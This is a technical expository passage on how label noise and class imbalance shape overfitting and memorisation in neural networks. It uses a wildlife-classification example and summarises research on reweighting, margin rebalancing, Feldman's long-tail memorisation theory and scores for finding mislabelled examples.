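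To estimate $V$ from one dataset, Nikolaou trains two models on separate halves and counts how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same wrong labels tend to make the same mistakes. In 225 tests on small datasets, choosing the interpolating method with the lowest $V$ gave an error rate that was on average 0.55 percentage points higher than the best choice. Choosing with a held-out fifth of the noisy data gave one 1.36 points higher. When the candidates included simpler models that don't fit every label, the lowest-$V$ rule did much worse than ordinary validation, as one would expect from the "deer" program.

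Nikolaou also notes that $V$ describes a learning method, averaged over many possible training sets, rather than a particular trained network, and that it is untested on large deep networks, because the experiments used only small ones and datasets of at most a few thousand examples. On the artificial task, the excess risk of one small network rose from 0.051 to 0.075 as the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, so neural networks cannot be assumed to be benign.

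Umar and colleagues compared networks with different random starting weights, checking whether test images that were close together in one network's internal signals were also close together in another's. In very large networks, moderate label noise hardly affected the hidden layers by this measure. The final scores for the ten classes did differ between networks, and they differed more when the labels were noisier. This suggests that much of the noise reaches new predictions through the last layer, which would also help explain why Stephenson and Lee could lower test error by changing that layer alone. But scores can differ without changing the predicted class, so the comparison doesn't measure $V$ directly.

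### Cleaner labels or a different capacity

Near the interpolation threshold, the data and the model's capacity can easily both be causes of the same failure. Suppose the wardens train a network of roughly the threshold size to the end on labels with 20% symmetric noise, and its error is too high. Any one of three changes might be enough to fix this. Correcting the labels removes the noise that distorts the network's predictions. Widening the network leaves every wrong label in place but can reduce the effect on new photographs. Stopping earlier lowers the network's effective complexity and keeps it from fitting most of the wrong labels.

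Wen and colleagues varied only the width of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Wider networks reached about the same peak validation accuracy as narrower ones but lost less of it by the end of training. Extra width therefore gave little advantage over a narrower network stopped at its best epoch.

Their theory makes the exchange between noise and capacity explicit for a linear classifier with two classes. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong labels and $r>1$ the number of weights per training example. After unlimited training, with high probability, the error on the true classes is at least

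$$\min\left\{\Phi(-2),\ \frac{\rho}{cr}\,e^{-cr/\rho}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2.3%. Noise and size enter this bound only through the ratio $\rho/r$, so doubling the weights per example changes it exactly as much as halving the noise. For any fixed ratio, the bound stays above zero however large the dataset becomes. With clean labels, or with noisy labels and early stopping, the error can tend to zero. This is a lower bound for a simple model, so it doesn't promise that the two repairs would be equally effective in a deep network.

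Wen and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why validation loss rose when they trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs, but not when they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200. ImageNet has more wrong labels, and with its million or so images, the ResNet50 had only about ten weights per image, compared with roughly 200 for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The two runs also differed in the network, number of classes and length of training, so this comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. The width experiment is more informative because it changed one factor at a time.

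Changing the network helps only with errors that a different network could keep from spreading, so it doesn't help with systematic ones such as the volunteers' confusion of wildcats with domestic cats. With random errors, the effect of changing the capacity depends on the network's original size. A slightly wider network may do worse if the original was just below the threshold and better if it was just above, so trying only one new size could mislead the wardens.

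## Why rare classes are overfitted

If a training set has 50 photographs of wildcats, a network can underfit them, getting even those photographs wrong, or overfit them, getting them right but new ones wrong. Some papers attribute poor results on rare classes to underfitting, because a few examples have little influence on training. Others attribute them to overfitting, because a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones.

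Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found that the same networks underfitted the minority class early in training and overfitted it later. They trained networks on 30 two-class tabular datasets with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. Training accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs. In most of the datasets, the loss on the minority class rose during the early epochs and its training accuracy fell to 0%. Later the networks fitted both classes, but their test accuracy was generally lower on the minority class, and the gap tended to be larger in more imbalanced datasets. The diagnosis would therefore change from underfitting if training stopped at epoch 3 to overfitting if it stopped at epoch 250.

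The imbalance ratio alone didn't predict the outcome. One dataset had a ratio of 100 but almost no overlap between the classes, and the network learned both equally fast and did well on new examples of both. Another, with a ratio of 42 and about 260 minority examples, showed no initial fall in minority accuracy. A third had a similar ratio and a similar overlap but only seven minority examples, and there the fall did occur. (A test set with a fifth of the data contains one or two of those seven, so the pattern across all 30 datasets is worth more than the test accuracy in any one of them.)

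### The initial drop in recall

Suppose the wardens train a network on only the 5,000 deer and the 50 wildcats. At the start it gives each species a probability of 50% on every photograph. Each deer photograph pushes the "deer" score up by 0.5 through the features that all the photographs share, such as trees and grass, and each wildcat photograph pushes it down by 0.5, so the totals are 2,500 up and 25 down. The pushes balance when the network gives "deer" about 99% on every photograph. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06, but the loss on wildcats has risen from 0.69 to 4.6 and their recall is zero. Each wildcat photograph now pushes by 0.99 and each deer photograph by only 0.01, so the network can start to learn the features that distinguish wildcats.

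Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the "minority initial drop". In one of their experiments, with two classes and a ratio of 60, recall went to 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority within the first epoch. To explain it, they split the gradient into the majority's part, $g_{\text{maj}}$, and the minority's part, $g_{\text{min}}$, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the minority's loss by about

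$$-\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert^2\,(1+C\cos\alpha),\qquad C=\frac{\lVert g_{\text{maj}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert}.$$

Early in training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio. If $C=60$, the minority's loss falls only if the angle between the two gradients is less than about 91 degrees, so even slightly opposed gradients make it rise. If $C=1$, the loss falls at any angle below 180 degrees. As the network fits the majority, $g_{\text{maj}}$ shrinks and the condition becomes easier to meet.

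Francazi and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the two gradients to the same length before every step. With full-batch training, the drop disappeared, and the network was better after about 200 epochs than the ordinary one was at any point in 3,500. With mini-batches, rescaling wasn't enough, because a batch contains so few minority examples that the direction of their average gradient is mostly noise. The drop disappeared when Francazi and colleagues also compensated for that noise, or when they put equal numbers of both classes in every batch. Because these experiments changed the suspected cause, they are much better evidence than the matching curves alone. The formula contains the ratio of the gradients, not of the class sizes, so an unusually difficult class could have the same drop without being rare.

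Recovery from the drop can take a long time. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights that fit the majority alone with the nearest weights that fit all the data. It proves that the two are close together if the minority's part of the loss has a small gradient and little curvature compared with the majority's part, as it does when the minority is very small. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on a two-class version of CIFAR with a minority of about 3%, first on the majority only and then on everything. The second stage changed the weight vector by only 0.6% of its length, yet it took 469 epochs on average, because the gradients in that region are tiny. Ordinary training uses all the data from the start and needn't settle so completely on the majority, so 469 epochs probably overstates the usual delay. Still, a flat loss curve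 doesn't prove that a network has finished learning a rare class.

### Learning times in a small-scale model

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, calculate the order of learning in a model small enough to solve exactly. They replace the network with a product of two matrices, $WH$. $W$ has a row for each class, and $H$ has a column of freely adjustable numbers for each training example, which stand for the features a large network could compute from it. Training minimises the squared difference between $WH$ and a label matrix $Z$. Each example's column in $Z$ starts with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class, and the column's average is then subtracted from every entry. The images don't appear in the model, so the class sizes alone determine what it learns first.

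A singular value decomposition splits $Z$ into independent directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures its size. If the initial weights have a small size $\varepsilon$, the share of direction $i$ that the model has learned by time $t$ is

$$a_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_i/\varepsilon^2-1)\,e^{-2\sigma_i t}}.$$

This share stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly to 1 at about $t=\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\sigma_i$, so learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value. With two majority classes, two minority classes and an imbalance ratio of $R$, there are three directions, each corresponding to a distinction between classes.

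| What the model learns to distinguish | Singular value (relative) | Learning time if $R=10$ (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| One majority class from the other | $\sqrt R$ | 1 |
| Majority classes from minority classes | $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ | 1.35 |
| One minority class from the other | 1 | 3.16 |

Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared this with a real network trained on four digits from MNIST, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network separated the majority digits from each other by step 40, majority digits from minority digits by step 150, and the two minority digits from each other at step 183. This is the order in the table, but with the first separation at step 40, the model would put the other two at about steps 54 and 126. The real network used cross-entropy and a different optimiser, and some digits are easier to classify than others. When 0 and 1 were the minority digits, for example,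 a network with a reweighted loss classified them correctly from the start.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rarer classes. In the MNIST experiment, weights inversely proportional to class size made the network learn all three distinctions by about step 70. In the small model, Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the inverse square root of class size. They prove that the slowest direction then takes at most 41% longer than the fastest, however large $R$ is. Without weights, it takes 216% longer at $R=10$.

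The small model ends up reproducing $Z$ exactly with or without weights, so reweighting changes when it learns the minority classes but not what it finally learns about the training set. Because the model has no new images to classify, it can explain why a rare class is learned late, but not why the network then fails to recognise new examples of it.

### Training scores cut off at the margin

For the late stage, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed. The classifier gives an example with $d$ features $x$ the score $\langle x,\beta\rangle+\beta_0$ and predicts the minority class if the score is positive. The features of the two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If $d$ is large enough compared with the number of training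 examples $n$, some classifier fits every label. Among the classifiers that do, with $\beta$ scaled to length 1, the paper studies the one with the largest margin $\kappa$, which is the smallest distance between any training score and zero. Long training with cross-entropy and no regularisation tends towards this classifier.

Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $\beta$ and $\mu$, which would be 1 if the classifier had found the right direction, and let $G$ be a standard normal variable. In large samples, the scores of minority examples follow

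$$\text{new examples: } s=\rho\lVert\mu\rVert+\beta_0+G,\qquad \text{training examples: } \max\{\kappa,\,s\}.$$

The scores of new minority examples form a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of zero. The training scores form the same curve, except that every score that would have been below the margin $\kappa$ is at $\kappa$ instead. The majority's scores follow the same pattern on the other side of zero. Because $\beta_0$ is negative, the minority's curve is closer to zero, so a larger share of its training scores ends up at $\kappa$.

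The pile-up comes from memorisation. With many features, every training example has chance peculiarities that hardly any other example shares. Adding a little of these to $\beta$ raises that example's score and barely affects the others. The average squared rise can't exceed $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$, a limit that Lyu and colleagues describe as a budget shared by both classes. The margin is largest when the total rise is the same in both classes, since otherwise moving the boundary would increase the margin. If 15% of the examples are in the minority class, the average rise is therefore $85/15\approx5.7$ times as large for a minority example as for a majority one, and none of it carries over to new examples.

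In their main simulation, Lyu and colleagues used $n=10{,}000$, $d=4{,}000$, a 15% minority and $\lVert\mu\rVert=1.75$. The classifier fitted every training example, and more than half of the minority's curve was cut off. Solving their equations for these settings gives 61% of minority examples and 18% of majority examples at the cut-off, with test errors of 25% for the minority and 3% for the majority.

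"Margin rebalancing" requires the minority's margin to be $\tau$ times the majority's. Lyu and colleagues prove that in this setting it changes only $\beta_0$, not $\beta$, so it has the same effect as moving the decision threshold after training. The value of $\tau$ that minimises the average of the two class errors also makes them equal, and is about 4.4 in the simulation's settings. The table gives the errors calculated from the equations and the lowest possible errors.

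| Classifier | Minority error | Majority error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 25% | 3% | 14% |
| Largest margin, rebalanced | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Best possible for the average of the two | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Best possible for overall error | 10% | 1% | 6% |

Rebalancing removes about 4 of the 10 points between the trained classifier and the best possible average. The other 6 come from the direction $\beta$, which moving the boundary can't correct. Rebalancing also raises the overall error from 6.4% to 10.3%, because majority examples are much more common. Even the rule with the lowest overall error misses a tenth of the minority, so not all of the 25% is due to overfitting.

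Under very strong imbalance, the outcome depends mainly on $d/n_+$, the number of features per minority example. If $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is well above $d/n_+$, the classifier does well on both classes without adjustment. If it lies between $\sqrt{d/n_+}$ and $d/n_+$, the unadjusted classifier misses almost every minority example, while a rebalanced one gets almost all right. Below $\sqrt{d/n_+}$, no value of $\tau$ does better than guessing. The wardens could lower $d/n_+$, which can cure the failure, by photographing more wildcats or by reducing the classifier's capacity through using fewer features, provided that the remaining features still separate the species.

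Lyu and colleagues looked for the cut-off curves in three real datasets and found that they fitted the training scores in each:

- images of dogs and deer from CIFAR-10, with 512 features from a pretrained network, 555 examples and a 10% minority;
- film reviews from IMDb, with 768 features from the language model BERT, 6,377 examples and a 2% minority;
- gene activity in two types of blood cell, with 2,000 features, 953 examples and a 20% minority.

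The shape of the curves therefore also occurs outside simulated data. But all three checks used only a linear classifier trained on two classes. In a network trained from scratch, the features can also adapt to the rare examples. If no classifier fits every label, the theory predicts a smoother distortion of the training scores instead of a sharp cut-off.

### Rare classes in deep networks

In *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022), Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues trained whole networks on imbalanced image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they kept 5,000 training images in the largest class and progressively fewer in the others, down to 50 in the smallest. The test set stayed balanced, with 1,000 images per class, so the measured accuracy on the smallest class had little sampling error. The table also covers photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and faces (CelebA).

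| Dataset and loss | Imbalance ratio | Training accuracy, smallest class | Test accuracy, smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 100 | 96.0% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 100 | 98.0% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM | 100 | 100% | 72.9% |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 100 | 100% | 61.5% |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 20 | 94.4% | 76.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the gap for the smallest class was 34 points. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, made it much larger. LDAM, which enforces a larger margin for smaller classes, reduced it to 27 points. Neither method prevented the network from memorising the class.

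Dablain and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the cross-entropy network, using all 5,000 images of every class. Average accuracy over the ten classes rose from 72.6% to about 78.5%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on balanced data throughout. A better boundary recovered about 6 of the 20 points, so most of the remaining gap must come from the features in the earlier layers. This resembles the linear theory, in which moving the boundary only partly fixes the problem. But some of the gap arises because those earlier layers had learned from fewer images than the network trained on balanced data.

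The network also relied on fewer features to recognize rare classes. In the four smallest classes, two of the last layer's 64 inputs accounted for more than 90% of the training predictions, whereas the largest classes needed more inputs. This makes sense if 50 images have less variety than 5,000. A network can identify 50 photographs of wildcats by a few details that happen to recur in them, such as one animal's markings or the log it sits on. Dablain and colleagues found that many of the strongest features of rare classes were only about half as strong in misclassified test images as in training. This is weaker evidence, because any network would tend to misclassify images with weak features.

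### Does reweighting help?

The wardens could multiply the loss on each wildcat by 100, so that wildcats count for as much as deer. With unlimited data, this would minimise the average error over the classes instead of the overall error. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that in large networks the effect of such weights fades as training continues (*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect.

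They also removed images from one class and increased its relative weight to compensate. The networks still favoured the larger class, so reweighting did not correct the imbalance, which is what people mostly use it for. Weight decay and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) preserved some of the effect of the class weights, but dropout did not.

The shape of the loss explains most of this. Once a network fits an example well, the cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the example's margin. A weight $w$ turns this into

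$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 is thus equivalent to requiring $\ln 100\approx4.6$ more units of margin. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and as the margins grow into the tens and hundreds, the extra 4.6 units become negligible. Weight decay limits this growth, and early stopping ends training before it has gone far, but dropout doesn't limit it.

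The weights still affect a network that is too small to fit every example, because it has to make some mistakes and the weights determine which ones increase the loss most. Reweighting therefore fails partly because larger networks have enough capacity to fit every example.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) argue that weights lose their effect because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They use a loss that falls as $1/z^{a}$ for large margins $z$. With a weight $w$, the loss becomes $w/z^{a}$, so an example needs a margin $w^{1/a}$ times as large to reach the same loss. This factor stays the same when all the scores are scaled up. They prove that the final boundary of a linear classifier trained with this loss depends on the weights. They also trained networks to fit every image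 in a training set with ten times as many cats as dogs. Weights improved test accuracy with the new loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. Across all their experiments, the new loss's advantage was as much as 9 percentage points, although results on the cats and dogs varied a lot between runs. Early stopping improved results with both losses.

Other methods adjust the scores inside the loss instead of its weights. The logit-adjusted loss, for example, adds a different constant to each class's score. By the argument above, a constant should stop mattering in the long run, just as a weight does. Yet in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this loss did about as well as their own on the cats and dogs, even though the networks had fitted every training image. Training in practice may end long before the constants stop mattering, since even linear models approach the largest-margin solution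 extremely slowly. Tuning had a larger effect than the choice between the better methods. Another loss, which also multiplies the scores, had a test accuracy of 58.6% with settings from its published range. A wider search added 10 points and put it 2 points ahead of Wang and colleagues' loss.

These results are compatible once we account for the length of training. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton had to train it for more than 100 before its predictions settled under the most extreme weights. Reweighting therefore works for anyone who stops at the usual point. For the wardens, it is sensible to reweight, stop at the epoch with the best average recall over the species, and then adjust the threshold for "wildcat" on validation photographs. Discarding most of the deer photographs also did well in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, but the network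 loses whatever it could have learned from them. Showing the network each wildcat photograph many times is closer to reweighting, but it also creates duplicates.

### A case where imbalance helped

Balanced data isn't always best. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. A possible shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples for which this shortcut gave the right answer. A run counted as a success if the network at some point got all 2,048 test examples right, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer on every one of them.

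| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | Successful runs, one-layer network | Successful runs, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The one-layer network had one attention head, the part that combines information from different positions, and the two-layer network had two per layer. Here the imbalance is between examples that fit a shortcut and examples that don't, while both labels remain about equally common. Training still resembled training with rare classes. The networks first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the exceptions wrong. Once the loss on the shortcut examples was close to zero, the exceptions supplied most of the gradient, on average about 17 times as much as the shortcut examples in the two-layer network at 90%. Chou and Hoang suggest that this larger gradient made the two-layer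 network replace the shortcut with the real rule. In the one-layer network, the exceptions also supplied more of the gradient, by about 9 to 1, but the network kept using the shortcut.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the result has limits. Some networks lost the rule again later in training. In a version of the task that used remainders after division by 3, one-layer networks did better than two-layer ones. In an easier version with smaller numbers, the larger network succeeded in every run even with balanced data. The benefit may also depend on the odd-or-even task. When the data for that task is balanced, no single number helps predict the answer, so a misleading hint could be a better start than none. Chou and Hoang's result doesn't suggest that the wardens would benefit from collecting fewer wildcats. It does show that minority accuracy can drop before a network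 learns successfully, so a drop alone isn't a sign that the final network will overfit.

### What to look for in each class

The two stages look different in the recall of each species, which the wardens should record from the first epoch on.

| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Early: training recall | falls to near 0%, while the loss rises | soon near 100% |
| Early: validation recall | near 0%, so there is hardly any gap | high |
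| Late: training recall | near 100% | near 100% |
| Late: validation recall | much lower | slightly lower |
| Late: training scores | many piled up at the margin | few piled up at the margin |
| Late: validation scores | spread across the boundary | mostly on the correct side |

A gap near zero for wildcats is therefore a good sign only if their training recall is high. In the late stage, the mistakes should also be lopsided, with many wildcats classified as domestic cats or deer and few of either classified as wildcats. If lowering the threshold for "wildcat" restores most of the lost recall with few new mistakes on the other species, the boundary was the main problem. If it mostly makes the network classify domestic cats as wildcats, the network's features don't separate the two species well on new photographs. With only five validation wildcats, the wardens couldn't tell these two cases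 apart.

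## Telling wrong labels from rare but correct examples

One of the wardens' 10,000 training photographs, labelled "fox", shows a black animal with a bushy tail. No other photograph in the set looks like it. A volunteer may have mislabelled a long-haired black cat, or the animal may be a black fox, a rare colour form of the red fox. Somebody who knows foxes could probably tell by looking. A training algorithm has only the other 9,999 photographs and their labels, which fit both explanations equally well.

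If a photograph labelled "fox" actually shows a black cat, a network that fits the label may classify other black cats as foxes. But if the animal is a black fox, deleting the photograph as a suspected error would remove the only example from which the network could learn to recognise black foxes.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation in a way that covers both possibilities. The memorisation of example $i$ is

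$$m_i=P_{\text{with }i}(\hat y_i=\tilde y_i)-P_{\text{without }i}(\hat y_i=\tilde y_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the recorded label and $\hat y_i$ the network's prediction. The first probability is for networks trained on the whole training set, and the second for networks trained on everything except example $i$. Both are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If networks trained on the black animal call it a fox 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 3% of the time, its memorisation is 0.95. For an ordinary fox, both figures might be 99%, which gives zero. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the value is above some fixed level, such as 0.5. Unlike the memorised fraction $M$, this measure doesn't require anyone to know the true classes, but for the same reason a high value doesn't show whether the label is right.

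Average memorisation over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap in accuracy, apart from the small effect of training on one fewer example. A gap of 20 points therefore means an average memorisation of 0.2, whether the network has fitted wrong labels, rare correct ones or both. This is one reason Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, object to using "memorisation" as a synonym for overfitting. Memorising some examples can lower the test error.

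Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the network once for each example, with that example left out. Usynin and colleagues describe a way to estimate it with less computation, by training many networks on random subsets of the data and comparing, for each example, the networks trained with it and those trained without it. Each run contributes to the estimate for every example, but large datasets still need hundreds or thousands of runs.

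### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that a learner has to memorise labels like that of the black animal, including some wrong ones, to get close to the lowest achievable error. The argument makes four assumptions:

- Each class is a mixture of many subgroups, a few of them common and a long tail of them rare.
- The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is.
- It can't infer the label of a one-off example (the only one from its subgroup) from the rest of the data.
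- If it fits that label, its predictions for other members of the subgroup improve.

With $n$ training examples, a subgroup that makes up about $1/n$ of the data typically appears once or not at all. Getting its label right lowers the test error by about $1/n$. If there are many far rarer subgroups, some will also appear once, but fitting those examples lowers the test error by almost nothing. Feldman calls the first kind of example "atypical" and the second kind "outliers". A single example isn't enough to distinguish them, so a learner has to fit the outliers too to get the benefit of fitting the atypical examples.

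In the simplest version of the model, all the labels are correct and each subgroup is a single point. Feldman proves that

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1 U,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

$U$ is the expected number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong, $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, and opt is the lowest error any algorithm could reach from $n$ examples. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a subgroup appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subgroups that do.

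In one of Feldman's examples, half of all photographs come from 5,000 subgroups that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million subgroups that each have a frequency of 1 in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 photographs then contains about 1,840 one-offs from the more common subgroups, which are atypical examples, and 5,000 from the rarer ones, which are outliers. A one-off therefore has only a 27% chance of being atypical. Yet a learner that guessed between two possible labels for every one-off would add about 9 percentage points to its error, nearly all of it from the atypical examples. Somebody who knew the frequencies could ignore the outliers and add almost no error.

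Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of about 15%.

The result depends on some subgroups having frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman shows that if every subgroup is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring training examples that are the only ones from their subgroup adds almost no error on new data, however many such examples there are.

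### Objections and later tests

The assumption about frequencies is hard to check. Feldman cites an object-detection dataset in which both the classes and the views of an object within a class, such as a partly hidden bus, have long tails. But the subgroups that matter depend on the features a network uses and may not match any category a person would recognise, so researchers can't simply count them.

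Fitting a label doesn't always affect other predictions either. The wardens' look-up program reproduces every training label without changing its predictions for new photographs. Feldman accepts this and points out that one can alter any algorithm for high-dimensional data to fit all its training examples, or none, with almost no effect on test error. The argument for real images therefore needs the fourth assumption, that a prediction for one example carries over to similar ones. This clearly holds for nearest-neighbour rules, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers. For deep networks, it is an inference from their resemblance to both.

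Arpit and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion after finding that regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their test accuracy. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted nearly every true label, although their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels anyway. Only two methods kept training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy. The experiments therefore don't refute the theory, but results from two methods are only weak evidence for it.

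Another test is differentially private training, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels by limiting how much any single record can influence it. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. The examples that private models get wrong tend to be outliers or atypical. However, private training also adds random noise, which could itself reduce accuracy.

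In the most direct test, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang searched MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for memorised training examples whose removal made networks much worse at particular test examples and left the rest unaffected. They found many such pairs of training and test images, and the two images in a pair were often visibly similar and unusual. Removing memorised examples also reduced overall accuracy significantly. This is good evidence that some memorisation is useful, but not that all of it is. The memorised images they inspected were a mixture of mislabelled, outlying and merely atypical ones.

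*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) extends the theory to new combinations of rare features. In its experiments, networks had to add up the values of three images. Most images were digits, but some were characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed the images separately before adding could handle test inputs with two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. With weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation, they did much worse. In the accompanying theory for linear models, if the training targets contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the bound on the error for a combination of $t$ one-off features is $\sigma^2t$, so memorised errors may add up when rare features are combined.

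### How label errors and rarity compound

When labels may be wrong, Feldman's formula multiplies the benefit of fitting a one-off example by the difference between the probability that its label is correct and the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose the wardens' labels have 20% symmetric noise and the five species are equally likely for an unfamiliar-looking photograph. The recorded label then has an 80% probability of being right and each alternative has 5%, so fitting it is still worth three-quarters as much as with clean labels. But if a mislabelled photograph belongs to a common subgroup, the learner can infer the right label from the subgroup's other photographs, and memorising the wrong one can only hurt.

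With unequal classes, the benefit can vanish at a much lower noise rate. Take 10,000 records, of which 1% belong to a minority class, and flip 1% of the labels in each class:

| | Labelled minority | Labelled majority |
|---|---|---|
| Truly minority (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Truly majority (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |

Half of the 198 records labelled as minority are wrong, compared with one of the 9,802 labelled as majority. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the records is in the minority and a share $q$ of the labels is flipped, the wrong share of the minority labels is

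$$\frac{q(1-\pi)}{q(1-\pi)+\pi(1-q)}.$$

This is one half whenever $q=\pi$, however small both are. In that case, a one-off record labelled as minority is equally likely to belong to either class if nothing else about it indicates its class. Fitting its label then does not reduce the expected overall error, but it may still be worthwhile for someone who cares more about recall on the minority.

The imbalance also makes the errors harder to spot early in training. In the earlier example with 5,000 deer and 50 wildcats, the network first classified every photograph as a deer. A deer mislabelled "wildcat" would then have the same high loss as a real wildcat. Later, a network can learn what typical deer look like and predict "deer" despite the wrong label, but by then it may also have started to memorise.

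One remedy is to check every record labelled as minority. In the table, that means checking 198 records, 2% of the dataset, to find 99 of the 100 errors. Deleting those records without checking them would also remove 99 of the 100 real minority examples.

### Scores for finding wrong labels

Most automatic methods score each training example based on its training dynamics, and they rely on networks usually learning correct labels before wrong ones. In the table, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\tilde y$ is the recorded label.

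| Score | Definition | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $-\ln p_{\tilde y}$, at one epoch or averaged over several | high |
| Average margin | score of the recorded label minus the best competing score, averaged over training | low |
| Forgetting events | number of times the prediction changes from the recorded label to another | high |
| Error norm (EL2N) | length of the vector $p-e_{\tilde y}$, usually early in training ($e_{\tilde y}$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere) | high |
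| Signed entropy | entropy of $p$, counted as positive if the prediction matches the label and negative otherwise, summed over epochs | low |

The error norm is the same quantity as the length of the push on the scores in the earlier example with 1,000 dogs.

Loss, margin and error norm all measure how strongly the network's prediction disagrees with the label, so they can't distinguish a correctly labelled black fox that the network classifies as a cat from a black cat labelled "fox". *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the error norm is also high for ambiguous but correctly labelled images, and combines it with other measures, such as the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label. This can keep a hard example from being mistaken for a wrong label if it belongs to a well-populated subgroup,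 but not if it has no neighbours of its own kind.

Fang and colleagues also compare each example's error norm with the median for its recorded class, so that a whole class doesn't look mislabelled just because it is hard. This is sensible for rare classes, but the median is only a safe reference if most labels in the class are right, which is no longer true with 99 right and 99 wrong labels.

Counting forgetting events has a different weakness, because a network often fits a wrong label so late in training that it has little time left to forget it. Wrong labels can then have fewer forgetting events than correct ones, in which case flagging the examples with the highest counts does worse than chance at finding wrong labels.

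The signed entropy score is meant to separate hard examples from wrong labels. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, noticed that a network can stay as uncertain about a hard but correctly labelled image as about a mislabelled one. During training, however, its predictions usually come to match the correct label, while they continue to differ from the wrong one. The score is negative when the prediction differs from the label and positive when it matches, so a hard image's later positive values can cancel its earlier negative ones.

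They tested this on medical images with artificial label errors that followed the confusions of a trained network. With 10% wrong labels, the sign raised the F1 score from 35% to 48% on skin lesions and from 52% to 73% on prostate tissue. The average margin scored 43% and 61% on the same data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged labels that are wrong and the share of wrong labels that are flagged, so at an F1 of 48%, at least one of those shares is below half.

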